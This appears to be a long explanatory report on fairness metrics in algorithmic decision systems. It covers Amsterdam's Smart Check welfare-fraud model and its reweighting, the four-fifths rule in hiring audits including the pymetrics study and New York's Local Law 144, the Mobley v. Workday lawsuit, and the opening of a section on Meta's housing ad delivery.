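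Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that largely adds up each input's separate contribution, so that staff can see what raised a score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the system, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

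*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of public employment and welfare systems in use are rare. Amsterdam allowed one by giving its model and documents to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

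### Why the city chose false positive share

In 2022 the developers ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The outcome was whether an application was "investigation worthy", a broader category than fraud. Lighthouse Reports published the first four rows below, and the last two follow from them by arithmetic.

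| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the four published measures. The model flagged more of them, wrongly flagged a larger share of the whole group, and wrongly flagged far more of those whose applications were in order. Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more often mistaken. Someone who compared only how reliable the flags were for each group would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

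Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share across groups because it reasoned that the main harm lay in being investigated without cause, and that this burden should fall evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because that measures how efficiently the model predicts and captures little of the overall impact on vulnerable groups. This definition is specific to its context, since the city's stated reason for it concerns what happens to people after the model flags them.

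The measure is also practical to calculate because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order, which it could learn only by investigating them.

But when base rates differ, wrongly flagging the same share of each group gives honest applicants in the two groups different chances of being flagged. Suppose the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to the Dutch figure of 13.70%. In the table, 40% of non-Dutch applicants had applications that did not merit investigation, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. The wrong flags would be spread over a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group, so a non-Dutch applicant whose application did not merit investigation would have a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. The city's definition suits a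 concern about how much needless investigation a community suffers, but an applicant who has done everything right has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

Neither measure records how heavy the burden is. Until 2007 the department visited every applicant at home. Both groups therefore had the same selection rate and false positive rate, 100%, under the most intrusive policy available. The city needed its other goal, fewer investigations, as much as it needed the fairness metric.

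### Reweighting the training data

The first model failed the city's test. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The developers tried to correct only the disparities by nationality.

They used training-data reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the model learns. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out the standard formula, which Kamiran and Calders devised:

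weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is the frequency a combination of group and label would have if group and label were unrelated. The denominator is its actual frequency in the data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city has 1,000 past investigations, 600 of Western nationals and 400 of non-Western nationals, and that half of all cases proved worth investigating.

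| | Actual cases | Cases expected if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 300 | 1.11 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 300 | 0.91 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 230 | 200 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 170 | 200 | 1.18 |

The developer counts the cases in each of the four combinations of group and label, divides the expected count by the actual count to get a weight, and retrains the model with each case multiplied by its weight. The labels stay the same. In the weighted data, exactly half of each group is worth investigating, so the model is less likely to associate an input common among non-Western applicants with error. Amsterdam's weights also made non-Western nationals with real problems in their files count for less and those without problems count for more.

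By removing the link between group and label, the formula pushes a model towards equal selection rates, which is not the definition the city chose. Ionescu and colleagues point out that it does this even when the user wants to fix a gap in error rates. Equal selection rates may bring false positive shares closer together, but the method does not guarantee this, so the developers had to check the result.

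Ionescu and colleagues measured whom the correction harms. They simulated 3,000 datasets in which the labels were accurate and the base rates of two groups differed by about three points. When the group with the higher base rate was a minority, reweighting cut the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the effect.

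Their examples are medical, where the harm is a missed illness. In a welfare check the harm is being flagged, so it falls on the group flagged more often. Reweighting moves flags towards the group with the lower recorded base rate, which in Amsterdam meant Western nationals. The fairness of that correction depends on whether the recorded difference was real. If caseworkers had labelled migrants' files more harshly, reweighting would undo some of the harm. If the labels were right, it would subject more Western applicants to needless investigation to equalise the totals.

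In testing, the method nearly equalised the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. It still wrongly flagged more men than women, but it looked fairer overall than the existing process, and the city approved a pilot on live applications.

### The pilot and its possible causes of failure

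Over several months in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Both disparities were the reverse of the first model's. The reweighted model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

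An account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, is more favourable to the model. It reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports provides stronger evidence on performance because it worked from the city's own counts of right and wrong flags. Those figures also have weaknesses, since the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of the analysis. Both accounts agree that the city could not show the model to be free of discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot for that reason in November 2023, and the city council backed him the following April.

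The excess of flags is the easiest part to explain. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate the chance that an application deserves investigation. If half of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, an application scoring 0.56 would have had only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The cutoff would have had to be about 0.94 for an application that just reached it to have a 56% chance. These assumptions are rough, because the share that caseworkers flag is not the share that deserves investigation, but they show how far off the cutoff could have been. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have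 raised it.

A low threshold does not explain why the disparities reversed. Overcorrection could explain the reversal by nationality but not the one by gender. If the difference between Western and non-Western applicants was smaller in 2023 than in the training data, weights designed to offset the old difference would have led the model to flag too many Dutch applicants. But the city never corrected for gender, and the reweighted model still went from wrongly flagging more men in testing to wrongly flagging more women in the pilot. At least part of the change must therefore have another cause, such as different applicants, different judgements about which flags were wrong, or chance.

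The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so employees in the pilot could well have judged cases differently from those in the earlier test. A false positive is a flag that an employee later considers unjustified, so stricter or more lenient judgements could change the measured bias without any change in the model. Subjective labels may also have distorted the training data. Sennay Ghebreab, director of the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whom the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations would inherit their biases.

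It is also hard to rule out chance as the cause of the gender gap. Suppose half of the pilot's applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of everyone, close to the rates in the first table. The 22% difference would then be about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If the model wrongly flagged 30%, the gap would be about 6 points with a margin of 4.5, and chance would be unlikely to explain it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, and a larger sample would have helped show whether the gap was due to chance.

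The city corrected only for nationality, so the model could still be biased against other groups. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the difference, which the city had not checked for, grew after reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had predicted problems of this kind. He warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. A test on 1,600 applications could not have covered all those combinations.

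None of these explanations is established. At most, the evidence supports the claims that the threshold caused much of the over-flagging and that the reversal of the disparities had some cause beyond the reweighting. The definition remained usable in the pilot. Amsterdam applied it to live cases, got an unwelcome result and acted on it. Rotterdam could not do the same with its own fraud model, since it told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code designed to test for bias.

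### Whether narrowing one gap must widen another

Lighthouse Reports draws a more general lesson from the case. It compares fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias under one definition will "always" increase it under another when base rates differ. In particular, it says that reducing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically guaranteed to widen the gap in the false discovery rate, the selection rate or both. This claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems behind the COMPAS dispute, which show only that certain gaps cannot all be closed completely at the same time.

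The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had randomly cancelled one in five of the flags on non-Dutch applicants and changed nothing else. Wrong and right flags would both fall by a fifth on average, with these results:

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | After cancelling one in five non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 7.9 points |
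| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.2 points |
| True positive rate | 14.8 points | 3.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |

Four gaps shrink and the fifth doesn't change. Cancelling slightly more correct flags than wrong ones would narrow the fifth too. This shows that no theorem requires one gap to grow whenever another shrinks. Still, no city should adopt this policy, because it discards useful flags and treats applicants differently by nationality, which could be unlawful.

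The city's chosen measure is also easier to combine with the others than Lighthouse Reports implies. False positive share equals the selection rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so if any two are equal across groups, the third is too. All three can be equal even when base rates differ. The theorems apply once someone also requires equal false positive and false negative rates.

Ionescu and colleagues provide some evidence from simulations with trained models, in which reweighting narrowed the gaps in both selection rates and false negative rates despite unequal base rates. One exception was a decision tree that started with almost no gap in false negative rates and ended with a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction. The researchers did not report the false discovery rate, the measure that concerned Lighthouse Reports, so the simulations do not show how reweighting affected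 it.

In Amsterdam, reweighting did widen the gap in the false discovery rate substantially, probably because the retrained model in effect applied a higher threshold for flagging non-Western applicants, which made flags on them rarer and more reliable. Those flags had already been more reliable than flags on other applicants. No theorem covers the setback for parents, which Lighthouse Reports also calls unavoidable. It depended on how nationality, parenthood and the 15 inputs were related in this population, and a developer who had measured the disparity affecting parents could have tried to reduce it along with the one affecting non-Western applicants.

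### The decision to build it

Some of the project's critics thought the argument about metrics started too late. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on welfare policy. City staff presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it replied that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

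Its main objections were that treating characteristics such as year of birth as risk factors was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. The developers responded to the first objection by removing age and other variables, but no choice of variables or metric could have answered the other two. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Whether these benefits justify profiling every applicant is a question of proportionality that would remain even if all groups had identical error rates.

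Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* how technical work comes to miss such questions. Computer scientists solve problems by abstraction, drawing a boundary around inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The paper argues that fairness belongs to the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, so much of what matters falls outside the boundary. It names five resulting errors:

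- modelling only part of the system in which fairness is supposed to hold (the framing trap);
- moving a tool from one social setting to another where its assumptions fail (the portability trap);
- expecting a formula to capture the full meaning of fairness, which is partly procedural and open to dispute (the formalism trap);
- overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it (the ripple effect trap);
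- assuming that the best solution must involve technology (the solutionism trap).

Amsterdam avoided some of these errors better than most. It wrote instructions and ran training to stop staff from trusting the model too much, which addresses the ripple effect. When choosing its metric, it also considered how an investigation affects people. But the metric covered only whom the model flagged, not whether investigators then treated one group more harshly, and that stage can itself be discriminatory. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the Dutch benefits agency UWV found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily.

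The solutionism objection most resembles the Council's. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied for it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, and other advocates wanted officials to address the rising cost of living and the paperwork recipients must file whenever their circumstances change.

Green (2022) turns this kind of objection into a method in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. He argues that the impossibility theorems look so constraining because formal fairness is assessed at a single decision point, with everything around it taken as given. Under his alternative, substantive fairness, analysts consider how the decision relates to wider social inequality. Possible responses include reducing the inequalities that make groups differ before anyone is scored and changing the decision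 so that less depends on it. When a low score no longer does much harm, unequal error rates matter less, and so does the conflict between metrics.

In Amsterdam, the first response might mean simpler forms and help with filling them in, if some groups make more mistakes because the rules are hard to follow. The second might mean paying benefits on time during an investigation, or letting people correct an error without a penalty. The city has limited room for the second. A spokesperson said that Amsterdam had tried to stop punishing honest mistakes but that national law requires municipalities to punish them. Green's approach also doesn't settle whom to check while the law still requires checks, and that choice affects who is wrongly investigated. Substantive fairness gives good reasons to reduce the problem, but a fairness metric is still useful for the part that remains.

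The dispute over whether to build such systems has continued in the Netherlands. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a guide that treats fair profiling as achievable and covers an algorithm's purpose, context, data, testing and accountability. Van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports that the organisation wants a ban on risk profiling by governments and for public bodies to stop using it before a ban takes effect.

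### The caseworkers as the alternative

Cancelling Smart Check left the screening to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. While developing the model, the team had also measured wrong flags in the existing process, which few developers do. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. The model disadvantaged the same groups in the pilot.

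Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that cancelling it meant choosing the old process, with its biases. He thought many of de Zwart's concerns about layered biases applied equally to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the Council had always maintained this. She considered it a reason to reform the process and saw no merit in automating it.

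A common reply is that software does more damage because it operates on a larger scale. The Correspondent's *Can you expect algorithms to be unbiased?* contrasts the harm one prejudiced civil servant could do with a Dutch project that analysed the water use of 63,000 people to look for fraud. The argument is weaker in Amsterdam, where caseworkers already screened every application. Still, a fault in a single model affects every applicant in the same way, whereas some caseworkers may be stricter than others. This uniformity also makes a model's faults easier to measure and correct, provided that somebody checks for them.

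The pilot could not show whether the model or the old screening was fairer. Although employees reviewed applications during the pilot, Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the biases of the two. In a proper comparison, caseworkers and the model would have screened the same applications independently, and investigators would have checked the flagged ones without knowing whether a caseworker or the model had flagged them. They would also have checked a random sample of applications that neither had flagged, to estimate how many cases both had missed.

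Amsterdam's decision to stop was reasonable given the evidence it had. The model was supposed to reduce both investigations and bias, and it had demonstrably done neither. That is a reason not to replace the caseworkers with this model, but it doesn't justify how they work now. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

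## Hiring tests judged by a legal threshold

Amsterdam had to work out its own fairness metric, but employers in the United States have had an official one since 1978. That year, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, and other agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The guidelines' four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for a group's impact ratio. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice works against a race, sex or ethnic group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

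A low ratio among a handful of applicants may be due to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore apply a second condition from EEOC guidance, that the gap must also be statistically significant. They calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1−p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ their numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups combined. If z is at least 1.96, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time. Suppose a tool selects 60% of one group and 45% of another, for an impact ratio of 0.75. With 30 applicants in each group, z is about 1.2 and the gap could easily be luck. With 100 in each, z is about 2.1 and the tool shows adverse impact.

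### What the rule asks and what it leaves out

The rule suits engineers because it needs only the number of people in each group who applied and the number who got through. Error-rate metrics also require knowing who was qualified, and an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done the job. A developer can calculate the ratio on test data and adjust the model until every group is above 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rule has widely shaped standards for auditing hiring algorithms, although the EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

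A lottery would pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio close to 1, but it would not help the employer identify who can do the work. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines* treat that separately, as a question of validity. Their questions and answers cover three kinds of evidence: that scores correlate with job performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job requires. An employer can use such evidence to defend a test that has adverse impact, so a ratio below 0.8 opens an inquiry but does not settle it. The guidelines do not require a validity study when a test has no adverse impact, so a useless test that passes the four-fifths rule may never be checked.

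The ratio is also a poor measure of differences in rejection rates. A tool that accepts 99% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.81, even though it rejects 1% of the first group and 20% of the second.

### Four million applications through one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under its agreement with the researchers, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

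Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The target variable was resemblance to existing staff, a proxy for being good at the job. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average 58.2% of the pool. Each position drew an average of about 2,400 applications, so the researchers assume that an employer would usually reject the rest without human review.

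Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In a study the company funded, an outside team inspected seven of the models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. In 2023 the company's researchers published selection rates for all applications combined and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data, but a different result when they examined each position separately.

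| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

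The pooled ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which comfortably passes the legal threshold. Yet about one in ten of the positions the researchers could test showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended applicants for each affected position at the rate of its most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

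The figure of 10.62% already includes a correction for running many tests. A test with a 5% error rate, applied to 772 positions, will produce dozens of significant gaps by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results from least to most likely to be chance and applies a stricter standard when few of them are strong. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. This share is a false discovery rate, calculated here over positions rather than people. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) show significant gaps, up from 82. Bommasani and colleagues think the higher figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can investigate one suspicious position without running all 772 tests.

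Race data were missing for about 60% of applicants. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, which left more than half of the 1,746 positions untested for adverse impact against Black applicants. They expect their totals to be underestimates because some affected positions and people went uncounted. That is likely, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race perform differently from those who don't.

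The study has other limits. Many of the applicants were outside the United States, and London was the most common city, so the study applies an American legal test to some people whom American law does not cover. The researchers had no measure of whether the games predicted job performance and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well, so they do not claim that any employer broke the law. The data are also from 2018 to 2022 and from one vendor, whose games may behave differently from other kinds of screening, such as résumé ranking by language models.

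It is unclear why the attempt to remove bias fell short. One possibility is that applicants for a given job played the games differently from the people on whom pymetrics had checked the model, so a constraint that held in testing did not hold for the applicants.

The study also measured how often people were rejected from every position they applied to, a harm the four-fifths rule cannot detect because it compares only groups. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected from all ten. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, repeated rejection was about as common as would be expected if the companies had decided independently.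 The researchers attribute the difference to the shared vendor, whose models repeatedly assessed the same stored game results.

They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people do not apply for every job. When they limited the simulation to positions that shared applicants with those a person had applied to, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

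### How pooling changes the ratio

Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, explained the effect of averaging in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). She described a model that selects too many members of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. The invented figures below illustrate that case and a second one, in which pooling misleads in the opposite direction.

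| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs pooled | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Job that accepts most applicants | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Job that accepts few applicants | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 1.00 |
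| Both jobs pooled | 260 of 400 (65%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.54 |

In the first pair of jobs, each test has adverse impact against one of the groups, but the pooled ratio is exactly 1. In the second pair, each test selects both groups at the same rate, but the pooled ratio is far below 0.8 because most Black applicants applied for the job that was harder to get. Either separate or pooled analysis can therefore reveal a gap where the other finds none.

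Bana told Dunham that the warehouse and finance pattern roughly matched what the team had found. I read the published counts a little differently. If opposite biases had mostly cancelled out, many positions should show adverse impact against White applicants, but only 4 of 877 do. More probably, the 690 positions with smaller gaps, or none that the test could detect, diluted the 82 with large ones. Pooling by occupation also hid most of the problem. In computer and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, even though one position in six showed adverse impact.

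Federal guidance assesses adverse impact job by job. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a vendor who pools figures across jobs misreads that guidance, or at least reads it incompletely, because it was written with a single employer in mind. Their reading fits how people experience hiring, since an applicant for a finance job gains nothing from a generous test for warehouse jobs. But assessing each job separately means smaller samples, so there are more gaps between groups that no statistical test can distinguish from chance.

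The choice of comparison group also affects the results. The researchers repeated their analysis with groups defined by race and sex together, comparing Black women, for example, with whichever combined group had the highest selection rate. On that basis, 43.84% of Black women's applications and 35.43% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them. For Black applicants overall, the share was about 39%, up from 26% when the comparison was by race alone. Part of the increase arises because the highest selection rate tends to be higher when there are more groups, which lowers the other groups' ratios. Even White applicants' average ratio across positions fell, from 0.96 to 0.92 for men and 0.91 for women.

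The researchers used the same formula throughout, but the verdict depended on what they counted as one test, which groups they compared, and how many applicants a position needed before they would test it. The 0.8 threshold does not determine any of these choices, and each needs a justification based on how employers use the tool.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City made different choices when it wrote impact ratios into law. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

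Auditors must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. They use selection rates if the tool selects people, or the share of each group that scored above the sample's median if it gives scores. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a result of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

A ratio calculated at the median can differ from the ratio in an employer's actual decisions. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take a test, and 50 from each score above the median. The audit's ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those come from the first group, the ratio of the two groups' interview rates is 0.33.

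The law also differs from federal guidance in its unit of analysis. An auditor may pool data from several employers and kinds of job, and an employer may rely on an audit that contains little or none of that employer's data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they examined. Several employers appeared to have published results from the same analysis of a tool from the vendor HireVue. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios, so a tool with the pymetrics pattern could pass such an audit every year.

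Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and extracting 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in about 53% of the audits, and at least one was above 1 in 54%. A ratio above 1 should be impossible when the comparison is with the most selected group. The auditors had generally disagreed about which groups were eligible for comparison, partly because the law lets them omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

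The law also permits test data when there is too little historical data. About 16% of the reports used it, and in one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to produce ratios near 1 whatever the real tool does.

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates a group could have if every applicant with missing data belonged to it. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 known members of a group, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. The group's true rate could be anywhere from 50/150 to 100/150. If the most selected group has a rate of 55%, the reported ratio would be 0.91, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.61 or as high as 1.21. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers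 acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

### Whether employers comply

An earlier search by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found only 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to a gap in the law: employers have so much discretion to decide whether a tool falls within its scope that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. In the audits they found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This is compatible with the later finding that half of audits contained a ratio below 0.8, because each audit reports many ratios and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count.

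The New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement more harshly, in a review covering July 2023 to June 2025 and published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt describe the findings in more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out the bias audits that the law requires.

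The Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's telephone line, and most never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found hardly any non-compliance, while the Comptroller found 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported.

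### Mobley v. Workday and federal enforcement

Applicants can also sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software vendor Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software and was rejected every time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed claims of disparate impact, the legal theory behind the four-fifths rule. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

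Workday was not the employer, so Mobley argues that it acted as the employers' agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the court let the case proceed in July 2024 and, in May 2025, gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective claim under the federal age discrimination law. The case listing in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* shows that the judge ruled against Workday twice more in 2026, refusing in June to remove the claims under California law and in July to allow an immediate appeal on the age claims.

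In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that the case concerns three different features, which each customer switches on and configures for itself, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of those who joined. Workday also says that applicants report the same rejections and silence whether they applied to the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature or the nearly 500 that had not. Those reports are weak evidence either way, because people who join such a case have mostly been rejected. Comparing selection rates by group at the two sets of employers would be more informative.

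Missing data are a problem here as well. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records disclosed in the case do not contain it. New York's audits would not have helped, since they cover neither age nor disability.

The case matters more because the federal government has retreated from disparate impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The EEOC had explained how existing rules apply to algorithms in *Title VII and AI* (2023), and had supported Mobley in court. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency later deleted the guidance it had cited in his support. The change should not be exaggerated, because Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never brought its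 own case over an employer's use of AI, even before the order.

An executive order cannot repeal the statutes that private plaintiffs rely on. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025), the law firm Fisher Phillips predicted fewer federal cases and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs.

Judge Rita Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027, and a central issue will be whether to analyse the use of its system as a whole or separately for each job. At the preliminary stage, the court accepted that using the system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants could count as one policy. Workday now argues that its role can only be judged job by job. In the pymetrics study, analysing each job separately revealed disparities that were not visible in the pooled figures, but in this lawsuit it could split one large claim into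 thousands of small ones, many with too few applicants to show a statistically significant gap.

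## Meta's housing adverts and a court-approved numerical target

Some people never apply for a job or a home because they never see the advert. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses a target audience, such as all adults in a city, and Meta's delivery system then decides who in that audience sees the advert. In 2022 the US government and Meta settled a lawsuit over how that system delivered housing adverts. They later agreed on a numerical limit on how far the people who see an advert may differ from the people who could have seen it.

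### How neutral targeting reaches a skewed audience

Whenever a user could see an advert, Meta runs an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta choose the bids.

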